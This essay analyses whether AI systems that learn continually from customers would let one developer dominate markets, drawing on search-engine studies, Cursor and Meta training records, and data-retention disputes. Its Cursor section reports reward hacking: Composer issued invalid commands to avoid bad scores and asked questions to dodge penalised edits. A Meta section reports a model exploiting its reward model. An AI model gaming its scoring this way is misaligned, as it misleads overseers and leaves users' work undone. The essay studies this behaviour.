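Hagiu and Wright show that a newcomer with less data can still take the market by pricing low early on, if it is better at learning. Suppose an established AI worker has reached its ceiling and is worth $10,000 a year to each customer. A newcomer's is worth $6,000 in its first year, $9,000 in its second and $12,000 a year from then on, and both cost the same to run. To win a customer, the newcomer must sell at $4,000 below cost in the first year and $1,000 below in the second. It then earns $2,000 a year. If money a year away is worth 10 percent less than money now, the losses come to $4,900 in today's terms and the later profits to $16,200. If the newcomer's ceiling were also $10,000, it would never recover its early losses.

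*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller with a gloomier conclusion. In the model, data about users makes innovation cheaper, so when a small firm launches something better, the dominant firm copies it quickly and at lower cost. Investors expect this and don't fund the small firm, so the market tips even if the small firm has superior technology. The dominant firm can then put less effort into innovation. This seems right for features that a company designs around its users' habits. It is less obvious that records of legal work would help a developer copy a rival's better learning algorithm.

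One field can tip without the others tipping too. If lessons from one field don't carry over to others, each field could tip towards a different developer, as Sutskever expects.

### Evidence from web search

Search engines have learned from their users for decades. Each click is evidence about which result the user wanted, and Google, with about 90 percent of the market, collects far more clicks than any competitor.

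Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, to measure the value of the clicks. In April 2020 Cliqz answered 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its past user data, from 0.1 percent to all of it, without changing its algorithm. More than 560 people then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine they came from.

Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare queries were much worse than Google's, but were still improving when it used all its data. Each rare query typically came in about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of the traffic. We therefore can't infer much from diminishing returns on common tasks about a product whose users mostly want uncommon ones. Legal work may well be like this, with a few standard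 contracts and many unusual disputes.

Cliqz had a partial substitute for Google's data. Its browser software anonymously recorded what people searched for and clicked on at any search engine, including Google. This was evidently not enough for the rare queries. Soon after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

Klein and colleagues also describe a trial in which Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller Chinese search engine that used data from the market leader. They cut off this data for randomly chosen users, and those users clicked on the engine's search suggestions 4.6 percent less often.

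Extra data seems to matter less to a search engine that is already large. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how its click-through rate, a standard measure of relevance, rises as people repeat a new query. Each doubling of searches added roughly the same number of percentage points. They calculated that Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. This part of their work rests on strong assumptions, and they call it more speculative than the rest.

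An older natural experiment detected no effect from keeping search records for less time, but it doesn't show that old search data has no value. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept certain records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2014), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, detected no change in how often British users then went on to another search page, which would suggest that the first search had failed. But both companies were mostly removing the information that identified users, and could keep learning from anonymous clicks. The estimates are also imprecise. On average, each follow-up search site received 0.85 percent of a search engine's outgoing clicks, and the two-month result for Yahoo is compatible with an increase of about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly a quarter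 of that share.

A separate question is whether users respond to better results. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 people in the United States. They paid some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For some of these users, software on their computers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These users noticed that the results were worse and rated Bing lower. Even so, Bing's share of users fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, although the data can't rule out a fall of 9 points. Similarly, a US court found that Google's internal experiments suggested it could make its search significantly worse without losing much revenue.

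Allcott and colleagues then combine the two halves of the loop to estimate what would happen if a policy moved users from Google to Bing. Bing would gain data, improve and attract more users, but these effects would add only about 1 percent to the original shift. In the terms of the earlier example, bk would be around 0.01, far below the 1 that tipping requires, though the comparison is rough because their model of demand is different.

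A weak data feedback loop doesn't guarantee a competitive market, because habit and ignorance can also protect a dominant firm such as Google. In the experiment, a third of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing stayed with it when they were free to go back, mostly because they found it better than expected or had got used to it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if people were attentive, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort.

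Employers would probably respond more strongly to quality than search users do. A company that pays for an AI engineer has to deal with its mistakes, and may test several suppliers before signing a large contract. The findings on search engines are a good reason to doubt that feedback loops run away by default, but they are poor evidence of how large k would be for AI workers.

### What Amazon learned from selling more products

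Forecasting gives a cleaner view of whether learning carries over from one thing to another. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's forecasts of its retail sales. Amazon can gain data by selling more products or by selling the same products for longer. In theory both should help. If N is the number of products and T the number of time periods, relative errors should fall in line with

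1/√N + 1/√T.

In theory, quadrupling both the number of products and the time they had been on sale would halve the forecast error. In practice, forecasts improved the longer a product had been on sale, but having more products made essentially no difference.

If AI workers learned like this, rivals would struggle to match a developer with ten years of experience in litigation, but that experience would do little to help the developer design chips. This would favour specialists. But sales forecasting is a much narrower skill than doing a job, and a model that reads and reasons may transfer more from one field to another than Amazon's forecasting system did from one product to another. The training experiment in which mathematics practice improved a model's search score before it had practised searching is a small example.

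### AI products that learn from their users

The clearest commercial case is Cursor, which retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jacob Jackson, Ben Trapani and two colleagues at Cursor described the process in a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). In each cycle, Cursor scores billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Composer's work with users, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests whether the new version is worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

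This speed matters because the training works best on data from the same version of the model that is being trained. Records from an older version increase the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh records, the scores are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress. A company with few users would have to wait longer for each batch, so having more users is an advantage even though the method is public.

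Cursor tested the training with an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Users kept 2.28 percent more of the new version's edits in their code and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded 10.3 percent faster. These gains from one round of improvements are useful but modest. Jackson and colleagues don't relate them to the amount of use behind them, so nobody can estimate a learning curve from the results or tell how far a rival with a third of the users would lag.

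Composer also learned to score well without doing the work, a problem known as reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits dropped until Cursor changed the scoring.

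Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in live training but also harder to hide, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. The second claim is plausible for code, which usually fails visibly, but a client might not discover bad tax advice for years. In a field like that, a larger user base could make the model better at seeming right, which would attract more customers without improving the service.

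Much of Composer's progress comes from sources other than its users. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor credits a later version's gains to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. A rival can obtain all of these without any users.

Meta has published a longer record for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Meta tested the first seven internally and in small trials, released the product in July 2024, and then put out eight more by April 2025, training them partly on conversations with users. In week-long A/B tests, seven of these eight beat the version they were compared with. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in a measure of how many people used the characters and how often, and 19.4 percent in how much those people used them.

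Version 11 raised the amount of use by 18.2 percent, but version 12 lowered it by 2.9 percent. Meta trains these models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people will prefer. On examples from user conversations, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, the widest margin of all. On internal examples, this win rate was only 43.7 percent. Version 12 had learned to score well on the reward model but had become slightly less appealing to people. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

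Access to millions of users also helped less than one might expect. Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour too noisy to be the main signal, even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on paid annotators who compared responses. They tried several signals from users, including "love" reactions and written feedback, and used two to help select training examples: whether the user carried on chatting and whether the user gave a thumbs up. A smaller company could hire annotators too, but it would not have the conversations from Meta's own traffic that Meta's annotators judged.

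Conversation length is also a doubtful measure of quality. Longer chats are at least close to what Meta wants from a social product, but an AI accountant that kept its clients talking would waste their time.

Repeated use and retraining can produce much larger gains when success is easy to recognise. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with a small model of 4 billion weights. In each round, the model attempted planning problems, and the next version trained on a selection of the earlier attempts. Within five rounds, performance more than doubled in every area tested. The paper proves that selecting examples this way is equivalent to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt either passes or fails. Users who keep some results and reject others are therefore setting a training goal for the next version, even if nobody has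 written that goal down or checked that it is safe.

A program can often check whether a plan works, so a developer might be able to run this cycle without customers. User data seems most valuable when a person can tell good work from bad reasonably soon but a program can't.

### Whether a lead will become more valuable

Patel predicted in August 2026 that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training. The company with the best model would attract more users, who would give the model harder and more useful work and plenty of feedback, making it smarter still.

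This differs in emphasis from what he wrote in December 2025, when he expected rivals to copy each advance and each additional AI consultant to learn less than the one before. The two views are partly compatible, because a rival that copies the learning method still lacks the leader's experience.

A modest reading of the August prediction is very likely true. Use does little to improve a model with frozen weights, beyond supplying records and money to train the next version. With continual learning, each customer's use would improve the product directly, so having more customers would be worth more than it is now.

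A stronger reading is that the leader will keep pulling further ahead. That requires bk to be above 1, and no published study of a product that learns from users has shown a value that high. The search evidence suggests that bk is far below 1. The gains from Meta's eight releases neither grew steadily nor clearly ran out, and Meta was changing other things at the same time.

Patel points out that a company might give its hardest work only to the best AI. The search studies mostly miss this effect, because people ask Google and Bing much the same questions. If each hour of the leader's work taught it 50 percent more than an hour of the rival's, a threefold lead in usage would amount to a 4.5-fold lead in experience. With b at 0.3, the leader would make 36 percent fewer errors than the rival, instead of 28 percent fewer. This would affect the loop in the same way as customers responding more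 strongly to quality. No one knows how large the effect would be, and hard tasks often have the slowest and least reliable feedback.

Patel also expects customers to face high switching costs, which could preserve a lead without making it grow.

### The pressure to release early

He also predicts that developers will feel pressure to release their best models sooner. He gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since February 2026 and released to the public in June. With continual learning, he argues, a delay like that would mean giving up four months of experience, and a competitor with a worse model could catch up in that time.

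The advantage of a four-month head start would shrink over time. Suppose a rival releases four months earlier and both companies then gain experience at the same rate. A month after the later release, the rival has five times as much experience and, with b at 0.3, makes 38 percent fewer errors. A year after the later release, it has a third more experience and makes 8 percent fewer errors. If the later model makes 20 percent fewer errors at any given level of experience, it overtakes the rival within four months of its own release.

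The delay is far more serious if customers choose a supplier in those first months and stay, or if the loop is strong enough to tip the market toward one supplier. A developer won't know beforehand whether either is true, so the fear of missing the chance could produce the pressure Patel expects even if waiting would have done little harm.

A company can also keep learning while withholding a model from the public. Anthropic's staff used Mythos from February, though presumably for a narrower range of work than the public would have. In April, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations to help them secure their software, but withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). A continual learner could gain much experience from such a limited release. Meta's models improved over the seven versions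 before the public launch. Human judges preferred version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4 percent of comparisons, and version 7 in 46.2 percent.

Releasing an update too soon can also do harm. Meta's twelfth version shows that an update can make a product worse even when its training scores improve greatly, and Cursor tests every new version despite its five-hour cycle. If many customers share one model, a faulty update reaches all of them at once.

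A model's release date would become less clear. Patel notes that a model that changes every day has no single point when training ends and use begins, and suggests that governments inspect developers monthly or quarterly instead of before each launch. A developer under commercial pressure could then release an early, weaker version and let it become more capable while customers use it, without ever making a decision that looked like releasing a dangerous model.

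## Who controls the experience AI learns from

An AI lawyer would do much of its learning inside law firms, from their cases and the partners' corrections. Patel's argument for a single winner assumes that the AI's developer gets to keep what it learns there. If law firms can keep those lessons private or transfer them to another supplier, a developer could have instances working in every job in the economy and own little of what they had learned.

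The 2026 essay on agent swarms, which describes a scenario where everyone's agents are repeatedly merged, predicts that large client companies will gain more from continual learning than AI developers will, because the clients own most of the valuable knowledge that AI still lacks and have good reason to hoard it. A bank would merge what its own agents had learned but would not let anyone merge those agents with another bank's.

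### Local knowledge and the size of companies

The essay draws on two economists. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each hold a few of these facts, which soon go out of date, so no central planner could collect them in time to use them. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make decisions, and that prices give them enough information about the rest of the economy.

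A developer that wants one model to know every job has some of the planner's problems. The essay gives the example of paying former investment bank analysts to build bank-style financial models for AI to train on. Analysts' knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave the bank. An AI that learned inside the bank would stay up to date, but only while the bank gave it access.

Hayek was writing about people, though, who can't directly copy what they have learned to someone else. An AI instance could send its developer its weight changes, including skills that nobody knows how to put into words. Knowing that a particular ship is half empty would still be worthless a week later, but skill at finding such ships would last. A developer might therefore collect the skills without collecting the facts.

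Ronald Coase argued in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) that companies exist because buying everything in a market has costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. A company avoids these costs by managing the work itself, but management gets harder as the company grows. The company stops growing when doing one more thing in-house would cost as much as buying it.

Contracts for sharing an AI's experience would be hard to write. A bank can't easily check that a developer has deleted something, or list in advance which lessons its AI may carry to other banks. The essay describes common ownership as the alternative, with holding companies that buy many businesses, can require employees to record their work, and train agents on all of it.

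Suppose sharing experience by contract costs $5 million per business, while managing the first business a holding company buys costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on. The holding company stops after five, because managing a sixth would cost more than a contract. If AI halves management costs, the company stops after ten, but if AI also halves contract costs, the company again stops after five. The essay predicts that management costs will fall further than contract costs, as by its account they did over the past century, and that companies will therefore get bigger.

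If that is right, refusing to merge agents across company boundaries won't limit pooling very much, because an investor can buy the companies and combine them. An AI developer could also buy them. But the shareholders of a bank with valuable knowledge would want the developer to pay for that knowledge, so much of the gain might still go to them.

### Which companies would gain from a shared pool

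A company that keeps its experience to itself also misses what it could learn from others, and how much it loses depends on its size. The table assumes a shared model with 10,000 units of experience useful to a new customer, after excluding whatever is too specific to other companies. It uses the earlier learning curve, in which errors fall 20 percent with each doubling of experience.

| Company's own experience | Reduction in errors from adding the pool |
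|---|---|
| 100 units | 77% |
| 1,000 units | 54% |
| 10,000 units | 20% |
| 100,000 units | 3% |

The essay's argument is much stronger for the largest companies than for the rest of the economy. A giant bank could ignore the pool, as the essay predicts, but a small accounting firm would be foolish to.

Any company would do even better by using the shared model while keeping its own lessons in a private module, because it would get the full benefit of other companies' experience without giving its competitors anything. But if every company did that, there would be no shared experience to learn from. A developer that wants to pool experience therefore has to give customers a reason to contribute, and at present it also needs their permission.

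### What developers may do with customers' data

Anthropic and OpenAI dominate AI sales to American businesses, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies have looser rules for individuals than for businesses.

Anthropic trains its models on individuals' conversations with Claude unless they opt out. Before September 2025, it did so only if they opted in (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, and it doesn't train on conversations that the user deletes. OpenAI also trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, unless the user opts out, according to *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*, a third-party summary by BAA Atlas from May 2026.

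For business customers, by contrast, the default is not to train on their data. Anthropic states in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. For eligible customers, it also has a policy called zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. It restated both commitments in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

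These terms rule out the pooling that Patel describes, at least for businesses that haven't agreed to it. But companies that build products on AI models set their own terms, and Cursor already trains on its users' work.

Zero retention would also protect customers less with a continual learner than it does with a frozen model. A developer could delete every document a bank had sent and still keep weights trained on them. The bank's contract would need to cover those weights as well as the documents.

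### Why businesses were slow to adopt Claude Fable

The essay's main evidence that companies will protect their data is the reception of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as its most capable model for general use. The essay claims that most large companies did not use it because Anthropic stored their data for 30 days rather than not at all.

Anthropic required data retention so that it could detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. The requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, but Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable within a day or so, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), which cited a report in The Verge. *Anthropic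 Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Fable. Anthropic acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult.

Take-up of Fable was low. Ramp, a payments company that tracks what American businesses spend on AI, reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Fable made up 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic over about a month, and 11.4 percent of the money they spent. Those figures imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable as for Anthropic's other models. Ramp blamed the price and did not mention retention. Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, also blamed the price, noting that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to Fable at half the cost. Ramp's *Cracks in the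 AI Thesis Part 2* reported that some companies later made cheaper models the default for all their staff.

Fable's availability was another problem. Gizmodo reported that the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using the model days after its launch, and that Anthropic took it offline for everyone. GitHub suspended access to Fable in its coding assistant on 12 June (GitHub, 2026).

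Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed retention rules in an interview for *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. That article attributes the rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic describes the policy as its own.

The essay is probably right that data retention kept a substantial group of regulated companies away, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason for most of the companies that stayed away. Ramp's figures measure spending, not how many companies avoided the model altogether. Later sales can't separate the causes either, because when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, it offered eligible customers zero retention and also cut the cost of typical work by an estimated 25 percent, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

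The customers did get the policy changed. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, had predicted that Anthropic would back down once it saw the effect on its revenue. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and designed a system that keeps monitoring records in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention remains the default for Fable, and zero retention is a temporary option until the new system is ready. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

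Companies that object to 30 days of storage for safety checks would presumably object more to a developer learning from their work permanently. But they gave up only a somewhat better model by refusing Fable, and an AI that learned their business would be harder to turn down.

### Replacing an AI that knows the company

Dwarkesh Patel made the case for the developers in August 2026. He had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how AI companies would make money, and Amodei compared them to cloud providers, which sell similar services at high margins. Patel thinks cloud margins are high because switching providers is slow and expensive. AI companies currently lack this protection, since a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code.

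Continual learning would make switching suppliers like firing an employee who has months of context and training a replacement from scratch. For instance, a trained AI might do $10,000 worth of work a month, while a new one does $4,000 worth in its first month and improves by $1,000 a month. The customer would lose $6,000 in the first month, $5,000 in the second, and $21,000 in all before the new AI caught up. The existing supplier could overcharge by almost that much in total before switching would save the customer money.

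The developer may not keep this money. If two developers know that a new customer will later be worth an extra $21,000, each will offer a discount to sign that customer up, and competition could push the discount close to $21,000. Lock-in would then make prices low at first and high later without making the developers much richer. A developer with the only working learner wouldn't need to offer the discount, so the switching costs Patel describes are much more profitable for a company with a head start.

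### Discounts and refusals

Patel expects companies to see the trap and try to avoid it. He suggests two ways developers might persuade them to share their data anyway. Developers could subsidize customers who let the AI train on their sessions, especially sessions involving difficult and economically important work, much as Google gives away search. They could also withhold their best models from companies that refuse.

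The subsidies could get cheaper as more companies accept them, because withholding a method is worth less once competitors share similar ones. A bank whose method of spotting fraud earns it $1 million a year would want at least that much to share it. But if the shared model learns enough from other banks' similar methods to eliminate 70 percent of that advantage, the first bank's method is worth only $300,000 a year to it, and the developer can buy it for little more than that.

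A developer that refuses to sell its best model loses the fees it would have earned. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses a related case, in which a developer sells its own applications and can withhold its best models from companies with competing applications. Besanson argues that withholding a whole class of model brings longer-lasting profits than giving competitors slower service, because competition among ordinary models doesn't erode those profits. The strategy works less well where software makes it easy to route work to another supplier.

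Anthropic's retention rule was close to a trial of Patel's second method, although its purpose was safety, not training. Customers who insisted on zero retention had to stay with older models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to offer its most advanced models without keeping data. Anthropic gave way within three months. A developer with a strong rival can't easily insist on such a condition. However, OpenAI still reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, according to its developer documentation.

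Rapid progress also weakens the threat. According to the essay, many companies were still using models several versions old because their audits and approvals were slow. If next month's ordinary model will match this month's best one, a company loses little by waiting. It would lose more if the developer refused to let the AI learn at all, even privately.

### Why personal weights cost more to run

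A developer could let each customer's AI learn privately by giving every customer a separate copy of the weights. Patel expects this to be inefficient for small customers because of how AI chips work.

A chip produces each token by reading the model's weights from memory and doing arithmetic with them. Reading the weights takes as long for one conversation as for a thousand, so developers process many conversations together in a batch. If a chip can do the arithmetic for 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once, it will spend almost all its time waiting for memory when it handles a single conversation. With 300 conversations that use the same weights, reading and arithmetic take equally long, and the chip is fully busy.

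Large models such as DeepSeek V3 need bigger batches because they are sparse, meaning each token uses only some of the weights. Different conversations use different weights, so the chip still has to read nearly all the weights for each batch. If each token uses one weight in eight, the chip needs 8 × 300 = 2,400 conversations to be fully busy, in line with Patel's estimate.

When one person uses personal weights, the batch size is one. The chip can skip the weights that a token doesn't use, but reading the rest still takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The table shows the chip time per token on these assumptions.

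| Simultaneous conversations using the same weights | Chip time per token, compared with a full batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 times |
| 100 | 24 times |
| 600 | 4 times |
| 2,400 | the same |

The first row fits Patel's figure of 100 times or more. The gap would be narrower for very long conversations, because the chip also has to read each conversation's own context, and batching doesn't help with that.

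A large company whose staff and agents kept 2,400 conversations going at once could have private weights at no extra cost, while a law firm with 100 would need 24 times as much chip time for the same work. Small customers would have to share weights, and they also have the most to gain from pooling what the AI learns. A developer might therefore learn from thousands of small firms while the largest ones kept what their AI learned private.

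Small add-on modules would avoid most of this penalty, because the chip would read only the module separately for each customer. With a module one-thousandth the size of the model, serving a single user would take about 3.4 times as much chip time as in a full batch, instead of 300 times. Patel's argument therefore depends on whether two years of experience at a company will fit in a small module, which nobody knows yet.

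### Lock-in without a learning model

Customers can become locked in even if the AI itself learns nothing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a "deployer", a company that adapts a developer's AI model for its own application, as Cursor does. The deployer's staff learn how that model behaves and how to get good work out of it.

In the first period, only one developer has a model to sell. It charges a fee w₁ for each unit of use, and the deployer earns θ from each unit. The deployer chooses how much effort Q to put into adapting the model, and use rises in step with that effort. Adaptation costs cQ²/(1 + η₁), where c sets the general level of cost and η₁ is the developer's openness, which covers everything it releases that makes its model easier to adapt. The deployer makes the most profit when

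Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/(2c).

In the second period, a rival developer offers a model too. If the deployer stays, its experience divides its adaptation costs by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of learning. If it switches, it loses that saving, but it can reuse what the first developer made public, which divides its costs by 1 + η₁. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if

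kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

The first developer has three strategies worth considering. The table shows each one for one of the paper's numerical examples, in which θ is 10, c is 0.5, k is 0.03, the fee can be 2 or 0.8, and openness can't exceed 0.55.

| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Deployer's choice | Developer's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2 | 0.55 | Switches | 24.8 |
| Defend | 2 | 0.32 | Stays | 36.1 |
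| Dominate | 0.8 | 0.38 | Stays | 25.9 |

Here the developer earns the most by charging the high fee and withholding just enough information to keep the deployer from leaving. When learning is stronger, a low fee can be more profitable because it encourages use, and the experience gained from that use ties the deployer to the model.

All the experience in this model belongs to the deployer, and the developer's AI does not improve between the first period and the second. Leaving is still costly for the deployer because its experience is with one particular AI. Owning all its data would not make leaving easier. Patel's version would be worse for the customer, who would also leave behind the AI's own skills.

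Whether experience is portable matters a great deal. If half of the saving from experience carried over to the rival's model, the developer in the example could keep the deployer at the high fee only by cutting openness to about 0.12. If all of it carried over, the developer would lose the deployer if it were open at all.

Xu and colleagues show that a law forcing the developer to be fully open can reduce total welfare. A developer charging a low fee to build up the deployer's experience may respond by giving up on keeping that experience and raising the fee, and the deployer then adapts the model less. This harm can disappear when experience is portable, so a rule helping customers take their experience with them might do more good than one making developers publish more.

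### Taking the experience elsewhere

Written notes are the easiest kind of experience to move. If notes let the replacement AI in the earlier example start at $8,000 worth of work a month instead of $4,000, the customer loses $2,000 in the first month and $1,000 in the second. Switching then costs $3,000 instead of $21,000.

Using two suppliers all the time would also make it easier to leave one of them, but it splits the experience. If a company divides its work equally between two AIs that learn by updating their weights, each gets half the practice and makes 25 percent more errors than a single AI would. If the AIs share a store of notes instead, both can learn from all the work. The essay suggests that this may lead companies to keep using notes for longer, even though weights can hold skills that notes can't.

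A company can also own the weights. Fortune reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, reassure companies that nobody is using their data to train a competing product. Ramp found that only 6.4 percent of American businesses paying for AI used platforms that serve such models in August 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January, and some of them used the platforms for closed models. Among the services in between, Microsoft's Foundry lets companies apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data while Microsoft supplies the computing (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*).

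Owning a module trained for a closed model is worth much less, because it won't work with another company's model. Even a company with its own full set of weights will eventually want to move to a better underlying model. It should keep the records its AI learned from, including the corrections, so it can train the next model on them. Records take longer to use than a finished set of weights, but any supplier's model can learn from them.

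### Selling what an AI has learned

Companies might also sell their AI's experience to one another. The essay describes possible markets in trained models and collections of notes, and takeovers in which the buyer mainly wants what the other company's agents have learned. A hospital whose AI had learned from thousands of cases of a rare disease could sell what it had learned to hospitals that had seen none, after removing the patients' details.

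The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in the 1960s that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth before seeing it and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. Trained AI partly avoids this problem, because the buyer can test it on a few cases without receiving the weights. But a buyer that uses it for long enough could train its own model to imitate the answers. The hospital would also hesitate to sell to direct competitors, so trade seems most likely between companies in different places or industries.

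A market for what AI systems have learned would weaken both Patel's argument and Sutskever's. Patel's depends on the leading developer's experience being hard for rivals to get, and Sutskever's depends on a newcomer to a field having to repeat most of the leader's investment. If hospitals could sell any developer what their AI had learned, a latecomer could enter medicine by buying that experience.

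### Who would keep the gain

Each way of controlling experience favours a different market. The table assumes that the arrangement is the usual one across the economy.

| Who controls the experience | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|
| The developer pools all customers' lessons | Winner-take-all if lessons carry over between fields and one developer is far ahead; otherwise specialists may lead in separate fields |
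| The developer holds separate weights for each customer | A generalist oligopoly in which developers keep the customers they already have, or one dominant developer if it signed up most customers before it had rivals |
| Customers hold notes and records that work with any model | A generalist oligopoly or near-identical suppliers, with customers keeping most of the gain |
| Large companies own their weights, and small ones share a developer's | Large companies keep most of their gain, while developers compete to pool everyone else's |
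| Companies sell their experience freely | Easier entry into every field, with much of the gain going to whoever has rare experience |

A mixture seems more likely than any single row, because big banks and small shops have such different bargaining power.

How much customers gain from AI that learns from their data depends on competition between developers as well as on who controls the data. Suppose a bank has excellent records, and an AI that learns from them does $10,000 worth of work a month and costs its developer $1,000 to run. If two developers offer equally good AIs of this kind and the bank can move its records freely, competition pushes the price towards $1,000, and the bank keeps about $9,000. If only one developer offers such an AI, and the bank's best alternative is an older AI that would leave it $3,000 better off, the developer can charge almost $7,000, leaving the bank with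 little more than $3,000 from the same records.

The bank may not keep the $9,000 for long either. If all the banks' AIs are equally good, the banks will compete for borrowers and depositors, and much of the gain will reach the public through lower fees and better interest rates. A bank can keep more of it if its AI has learned something other banks' AIs haven't, which is why the essay predicts that large companies will hoard experience.

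## How long the first developer's lead would last

Patel's objection to Sutskever requires one developer to have a working continual learner well before anyone else. What that head start is worth depends on how fast the developer can use it. Let L be the lead time, the number of months between the first developer's working learner and the first rival's. If the developer masters r fields a month and the economy has N fields, it can get into all of them before a rival starts only if

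L × r ≥ N.

Suppose there are 800 fields, close to the number of occupations on the US government's list, and the first developer's lead, L, is six months. If the developer secures 20 fields a month, it will have 120 when its lead ends, and 680 will still be open. If it secures 200 a month, it will have all 800 after four months, two months before its lead ends.

| Lead time | Fields secured at 20 a month | Fields secured at 200 a month | Pace needed to secure all 800 |
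|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40 | 400 | 400 a month |
| 4 months | 80 | 800 | 200 a month |
| 6 months | 120 | 800 | 133 a month |
| 12 months | 240 | 800 | 67 a month |

This count treats every field as equally valuable, which is unrealistic. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so. The paper's benchmark skips industries such as real estate to focus on eleven domains, including chip design, law and finance. A developer with a head start would presumably begin with fields like those. If the second-largest field brought in half as much revenue as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on, the 120 largest fields would bring in 74 percent of total revenue. The slow developer in the example could then take most of the revenue while leaving most fields to other companies.

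Each field also takes time to master, however many the developer starts at once. Patel told Sutskever that a new employee at SSI is probably "net productive" within six months. If an AI took that long too, a developer with a six-month lead could start all 800 fields on the first day and would only just be getting useful work from them when its first rival appeared. If the developer starts s fields a month and each takes D months to master, it has mastered s × (L − D) fields when the rival arrives, up to a maximum of N. With 200 starts a month, a six-month lead and three months per field, it would have mastered 600. In the other 200, it would have had only two or three months of practice when the rival arrived.

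A lead of a few months fades if both companies then gain experience at the same steady rate, but it lasts longer if their workloads are growing. Suppose each company's volume of work doubles every three months from its launch. A company with a six-month head start would have about four times its rival's total experience for as long as the doubling continued. On the learning curve used earlier, in which errors fall 20 percent with each doubling of experience, the rival would make about 56 percent more errors. The gap would start to close only when the leader began to run out of new work.

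### What sets the pace and the lead

Patel argues that AI labour would spread through companies quickly, and much more easily than human hires do. In his view, an AI worker could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring people is also risky because it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas an employer that has tested one instance of an AI knows what the next will be like.

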